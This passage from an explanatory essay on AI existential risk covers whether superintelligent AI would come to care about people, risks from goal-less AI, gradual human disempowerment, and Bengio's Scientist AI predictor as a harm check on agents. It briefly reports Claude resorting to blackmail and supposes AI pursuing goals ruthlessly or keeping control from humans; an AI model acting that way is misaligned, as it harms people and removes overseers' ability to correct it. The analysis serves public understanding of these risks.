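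Empathy in this design doesn't have to involve feeling. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes LeCun's suggestion that a machine could feel "good" when it perceives joy in people nearby. LeCun puts "good" in quotation marks because it means a low value of a number the machine is designed to minimise.

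People can be joyful for bad reasons. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, warns that a system that searches for the best way to achieve a goal can pursue even a kind goal ruthlessly. A system meant to make people happy might find that drugging them is the surest way. If helping someone find a job produces 6 units of perceived joy and drugging them produces 10, a system that counts only joy will choose the drug.

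LeCun could add a guardrail against drugging people, but Russell's objection from their earlier debate still applies. Even an unbreakable guardrail protects us only from the harms it describes correctly.

### Would care arise by itself?

If superintelligent AI were bound to develop emotions like ours, nobody would need to build care into it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would truly understand other beings' pain, and that anyone who understood it that well would care.

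The essay replies by considering what curiosity does. People investigate things partly because they enjoy finding out, but a machine could instead calculate what new information is likely to be worth. Suppose a patch of discoloured ground has a 1 per cent chance of hiding treasure worth $1,000, and digging costs $4. Digging is then worth:

(0.01 × $1,000) − $4 = $6

The machine will dig without feeling curious. In the same way, the chess engine Stockfish doesn't need to look forward to winning.

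Telling such a machine how pleasant human emotions are would not persuade it to adopt them, for the reason Dung gave about paperclips. In the essay's version, an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes would decline to become capable of happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. Most people would likewise refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes, however satisfied it would make them.

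This is a good argument that intelligence doesn't require human emotions. It is weaker as a forecast of what companies will build, because language models learn from human writing, and Claude acquired emotion-like patterns without anyone designing them. The essay acknowledges that language models may turn out differently from its examples. Byrnes likewise thinks today's models are not ruthless by default, because they imitate people, who have social instincts. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he suggests these instincts also explain why we expect kindness to come naturally to other minds.

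Byrnes doesn't expect imitation to protect us for long. In February 2026 he argued that models relying on imitation would never get far beyond what people had already worked out. He thinks that to go further, AI must search for whatever achieves its goals, and he expects this to make it ruthless unless researchers find a way to prevent it. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge developed with Claude suggests that language models can now go well beyond their training text. That counts against Byrnes's view of their limits, but if he is right that going further requires this kind of search, these models could become ruthless too.

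Imitating human writing also isn't enough to make an AI care, because that writing is full of desperation as well as love. Claude's "loving" pattern became active when a user said that everything was terrible, and its "desperate" pattern became active before it resorted to blackmail.

### Caring badly

For safety, being moved to help people matters more than understanding or sharing their feelings. A fraudster who phones lonely pensioners may understand their feelings very well, and someone who shares another person's distress can walk away to escape it. A machine might be moved to help, in the weak sense of having people's welfare as a goal, without sharing anyone's feelings.

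Even real care can favor some over others. LeCun observes that parental instincts make people protective of helpless or cute animals, including some they might otherwise eat. But a person can love a pet lamb and still eat other lambs. Mothers also tend to put their own children first. An AI that cared deeply about one company's customers or one country's citizens might similarly harm everyone else for their sake.

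VanRullen points out that even a well-meaning AI might decide to end humanity for reasons that seemed benevolent, for example if it concluded that this was the only way to end suffering.

Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother also suggests a less dramatic danger. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or how it spends its money. Babies normally grow up and make those decisions themselves. If AI cared for humanity like a baby and never handed the decisions back, people might be safe and comfortable but permanently unable to shape their future, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

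## Could human control or survival be lost if AI had no goals at all?

The standard argument for existential risk needs an AI with goals, at least in the weak sense. A machine without goals would not resist being switched off or gather resources for itself, but people with goals would still use it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility in the machine. Besides misaligned AI, they list harmful use by people, failures in the organisations that run AI, and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. The motives in these cases can be entirely human:

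| Route | Whose motives drive it | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Attackers and would-be rulers | To do harm or gain power |
| Accident | Operators of essential services | A cheaper or more reliable service |
| Competition | Companies, governments and ordinary users | To keep up with rivals or save time |

### People who supply the goals

Carlsmith's report describes a dangerous agent that combines advanced capability with planning and strategic awareness. A person can supply the planning and awareness for a machine that has only the capability. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, worked roughly this way. It had no goals of its own, and its makers spent years on the planning and intelligence work. A highly capable AI could serve its users in the same way across many more kinds of task, and copying it would cost very little.

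An AI with no goals needs human direction, which limits an attacker. One person can direct only so many systems, and people who plan an attack together leave messages and payments that investigators can find. An AI that made its own plans would remove some of these limits, so goals can make misuse worse even though misuse doesn't require them.

A would-be dictator might prefer a machine that wants nothing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that every government depends on its soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd out of pity, or because a relative is in it. An obedient armed drone has no such reason to refuse, so in this case its lack of feeling removes a protection.

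In an April 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Yoshua Bengio said that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was "probably even more likely" than losing control to AI. He explained that he now saw a technical way to prevent unintended loss of control, so the comparison partly reflects optimism about his own research. He expected such a dictatorship to be much harder to remove than earlier ones, because its rulers could use AI to find opponents and shape public opinion. A few humans would still be in charge, but if their rule were permanent, everyone else would lose the ability to shape the future.

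### Failures that nobody intended

Suppose ten power companies each use a different program to forecast demand, and each program has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error on an unusually cold day. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten companies get it wrong together is:

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If all ten buy the same program and it makes the same error everywhere, the chance is 1 per cent. Each company sees the same error rate as before, so none has reason to notice the added danger. The danger arises even though the program only produces a number and the companies are just trying to keep the lights on. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that failures can become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure.

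They describe the problem of keeping up with AI as a *capability-control gap*:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time *t* that has serious consequences, and C_control is society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand, and a growing gap between the two doesn't prove that control has failed. But the formula helps explain why AI need not outperform people at everything to cause trouble. A fairly limited system can be hard to control if thousands of important decisions depend on it.

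Of the three routes, an accident seems the least likely to cause an existential catastrophe by itself. Engineers repairing an accidental blackout have no opponent, whereas a human attacker might change tactics to stop them. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that people live in many places and very different circumstances, and that even a worldwide disaster is not existential if the survivors can rebuild and still govern themselves.

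### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose their influence through competition, without any single disaster. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*, and connect the loss of work to the loss of control. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need human labour and thought, which gives those who run them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

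In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have wages to pay for it. If machines did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, as in Restrepo's model, unless governments redistributed it.

Governments have similar reasons to look after people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government spends $5 billion a year on technical colleges, and that graduates' higher wages bring in $8 billion a year in extra tax. Even a government that cares nothing for young people gains $3 billion a year by keeping the colleges open. If machines take over most of the graduates' work and the extra tax falls to $0.8 billion, the government loses $4.2 billion a year on the colleges. They will then stay open only if voters insist or the government values education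 for other reasons.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, so movements that destroyed their own followers tended to disappear. AI that wrote and spread most of what people read could keep such ideas going. This part is harder to assess because people would still have some choice about what to read and believe.

Humans could lose control without anyone intending it. A company that checks every AI decision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. Students may avoid a profession they expect machines to enter, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to use machines. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few equivalent obligations when they use AI. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people and institutions could disempower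 humans by following their own incentives, without "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or event behind it.

Fixing the economic problem could make the political one worse. If the state replaced lost wages with benefits, people would depend on it for income at a time when it no longer relied on their taxes.

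### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their money from a source other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call their countries *rentier states*, and the usual example is a country that depends on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, while the government can use its oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. They contrast this with South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

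*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, applies the comparison to a government that lives on taxes from AI. Such a government would have less reason to attend to its citizens, so the paper proposes introducing the taxes before that happens. But the tax would not make the government depend on people again, so citizens would still need a way to get the government to spend the money on them.

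In one respect AI could weaken citizens' position more than oil does, because an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and police stations. But oil money does not always undermine democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Countries that already have elections, independent courts and a free press when AI takes over much of the work might keep them too. The comparison is therefore a reason to worry about weak institutions, but we can't use it to estimate how often strong ones would fail.

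Oil states also show that people can lose influence without becoming poor. Many citizens of the Gulf monarchies live comfortably but have little say in how their countries are run. Kulveit and colleagues call the equivalent outcome under AI *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people would struggle to meet their basic needs.

### Votes, shares, laws and loyal advisers

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, answers that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend, draft and explain laws until hardly anyone could judge the results. British monarchs similarly still give formal approval to every law, and none has refused one since 1708. But the monarchy lost its power largely through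 civil war, revolution and the fear of more, so it is a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed.

People could also live off shares in the companies that own the machines, much as pensioners live off their savings. This would work only for people who had shares, and only while the state protected their property. Anyone who lost their shares could not go back to work, as some people who lose their savings can today. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic argues that shareholders would still receive the profits, so power would probably end up with a few people rather than with no humans. That seems right, at least at first.

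Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that would require a human to make certain decisions, tax AI profits heavily or prevent AI systems from owning property, but they expect companies to look for ways around any rule that costs them a lot of money. Countries without such rules could also grow richer and more powerful than those with them, so the rules would need international support.

The most interesting objection is that AI which faithfully served its users would warn them about what was happening and help them stop it. The difficulty is that good advice to each person can produce a bad result for all of them. Suppose two banks are deciding whether to let AI approve loans without human reviewers, and these are their profits in millions of dollars:

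| | Bank B keeps reviewers | Bank B drops reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A keeps reviewers** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 4, B: 14 |
| **Bank A drops reviewers** | A: 14, B: 4 | A: 7, B: 7 |

Each bank's loyal adviser will tell it to drop its reviewers, because that pays better whatever the other bank does. Both banks then earn 7, when they could have earned 10 by both keeping their reviewers. But the advisers could negotiate a contract with a $5 million penalty for dropping reviewers, which would make keeping them the better choice for both banks.

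It is unclear whether better advisers would reach such agreements. In a reply quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors says, without being certain, that even fully loyal AI representatives might not solve such problems. Very capable diplomats might end an arms race, or they might find new ways to threaten each other. The banks' contract protects the reviewers only because keeping them happens to suit both banks.

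*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that shared our aims might govern better. It also suggests we might be able to deal with problems as they arise. Much depends on whether people could take the decisions back. A city that lets AI control its traffic lights can return to the old timings within a day, but a country that has trained no judges for 30 years can't quickly replace its AI judges with people. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly hold that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to reverse it.

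### An AI that only predicts

If goals make AI dangerous, developers could try to build capable AI without them, as Eric Drexler has long recommended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a system, called *Scientist AI*. One part would produce theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Scientists could use Scientist AI for research, and companies could use it to check what their AI agents were about to do. It could also help researchers design more capable AI safely.

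Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a non-profit developing the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training would differ from that of a language model, which learns to continue text as a person might. Developers would label most sentences in the training data as things somebody said, and keep a separate label for measurements, proofs and other established facts. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the system has to explain why they wrote it, and the best explanation may be that they are mistaken. A user could then ask whether the Earth *is* flat, instead of what people say about it.

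The developers would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. If they rewarded a model whenever its election forecasts came true, it might learn to make forecasts that influenced voters. A system trained only to explain a fixed set of past data gets no benefit from influencing anyone.

To use the predictor as a safety check, a program would compare the risk of taking an action with the risk of doing nothing. It measures each risk in *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of harm. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent if an agent acts and 0.1 per cent if it doesn't. The difference is:

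ln(0.01 / 0.99) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 2.3

If the developers have set the limit at 1, the program blocks the action.

The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all the untrained, randomly set predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training data. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many errors that fit together, and that C is small because training never rewards harm. The proof assumes these conditions, so the reassurance depends on whether they hold in a real system.

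Even if they do, the proof covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents that people build from the predictor, or interactions between predictors. The system might also fail to recognise a danger if its data contain too little information about it.

Turning the predictor into an agent would be easy. A user could ask how likely each possible action is to achieve some goal, take the one most likely to succeed, report what happened and ask again. A simple program can choose the action. Developers already turn language models into agents in a similar way. The 2025 paper acknowledges that people could misuse Scientist AI in this way for military or economic purposes, and calls for security measures and laws to prevent it.

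Bengio now plans to build an agent from the predictor, because companies want agents. He told 80,000 Hours that the same neural network would choose actions and estimate their potential for harm, with training meant to stop it from choosing actions that exploit errors in its harm estimates. This design could produce a safer agent, but the decision to build one suggests that a capable system that never acts would struggle to compete. According to Fortune (2026), Bengio calls the pressure to automate work "irresistible", and worries that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

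Others doubt that the method would work. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that it has practical and theoretical flaws and could fail in the same ways as agentic AI. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports a concern that it will arrive too late, because leading systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable, but treats the predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent checks and controls on what agents can do.

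Scientist AI would do least to prevent gradual disempowerment. A company could replace its analysts with an honest predictor as easily as with an agent. Officials might also defer to it more than to today's models because they would have good reason to trust it.

### Are these scenarios too speculative?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict and organised resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but not how people might react and reverse the process. Expectations can also change what happens, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly cause political upheaval before AI could take it.

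This is a serious omission, since people do resist. Mental health workers at Kaiser Permanente went on strike partly over changes they feared would lead to automation. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance will be most effective while AI still depends heavily on human workers, and people who wait until they have lost their jobs may have little leverage left.

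Some critics doubt that existential risk deserves so much attention. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Several papers tied the danger to machines becoming conscious, and one assumed that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues want researchers and regulators to focus on how companies and governments use AI now, including society's dependence on privately owned systems.

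They are right to criticise papers that simply assume a dangerous machine must be conscious. Their criticism applies less to gradual disempowerment, which is mainly about institutions, and they searched for papers in September 2024, before Kulveit and colleagues published theirs. The two sides could support many of the same policies, since a government that can replace its AI supplier is better protected against a monopoly today and a permanent loss of control later.

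Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that researchers could check whether disempowerment is happening by tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much elections and other democratic processes still influence policy. If people kept their influence as AI took over more of the work, that would count against the theory.

### From disempowerment to extinction

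People could permanently lose control of their future and still live long, comfortable lives, so Sienicki and Sienicki insist that extinction needs a separate argument. A disaster would cause extinction only if the harm spread worldwide, attempts to stop it failed, and no group of survivors could adapt and recover. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the others. An attacker or an accident could start such a disaster even if the AI had no goals, but a disaster that kills a great many people may still fall far short of killing everyone.

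Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower path, in which machines outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Whether people become poorer depends on how fast the economy grows compared with how fast their share of it shrinks. If the economy grows tenfold while people's share falls from 100 to 20 per cent, they are twice as rich (10 × 0.2 = 2), though they control only a fifth of the economy's resources. If their share falls to 5 per cent instead, they are half as rich (10 × 0.05 = 0.5). Food could become unaffordable even sooner if machines drove up the price of land.

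Restrepo's argument that workers could fall back on a zone without AGI assumes they would keep enough land and energy to live there, which they would not under absolute disempowerment. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, personally estimates a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Others who take gradual disempowerment seriously think power is more likely to end up with a small group of people.

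It is also unclear whether this slow path could lead to extinction if AI had no goals at all. Factories that take farmland from hungry people must be filling somebody's orders. If a few rich owners place the orders, those owners will presumably keep themselves alive. If the orders come from AI agents still following instructions that companies gave them years earlier, the agents have goals in the weak sense, even if they feel nothing and nobody meant them to starve anyone.
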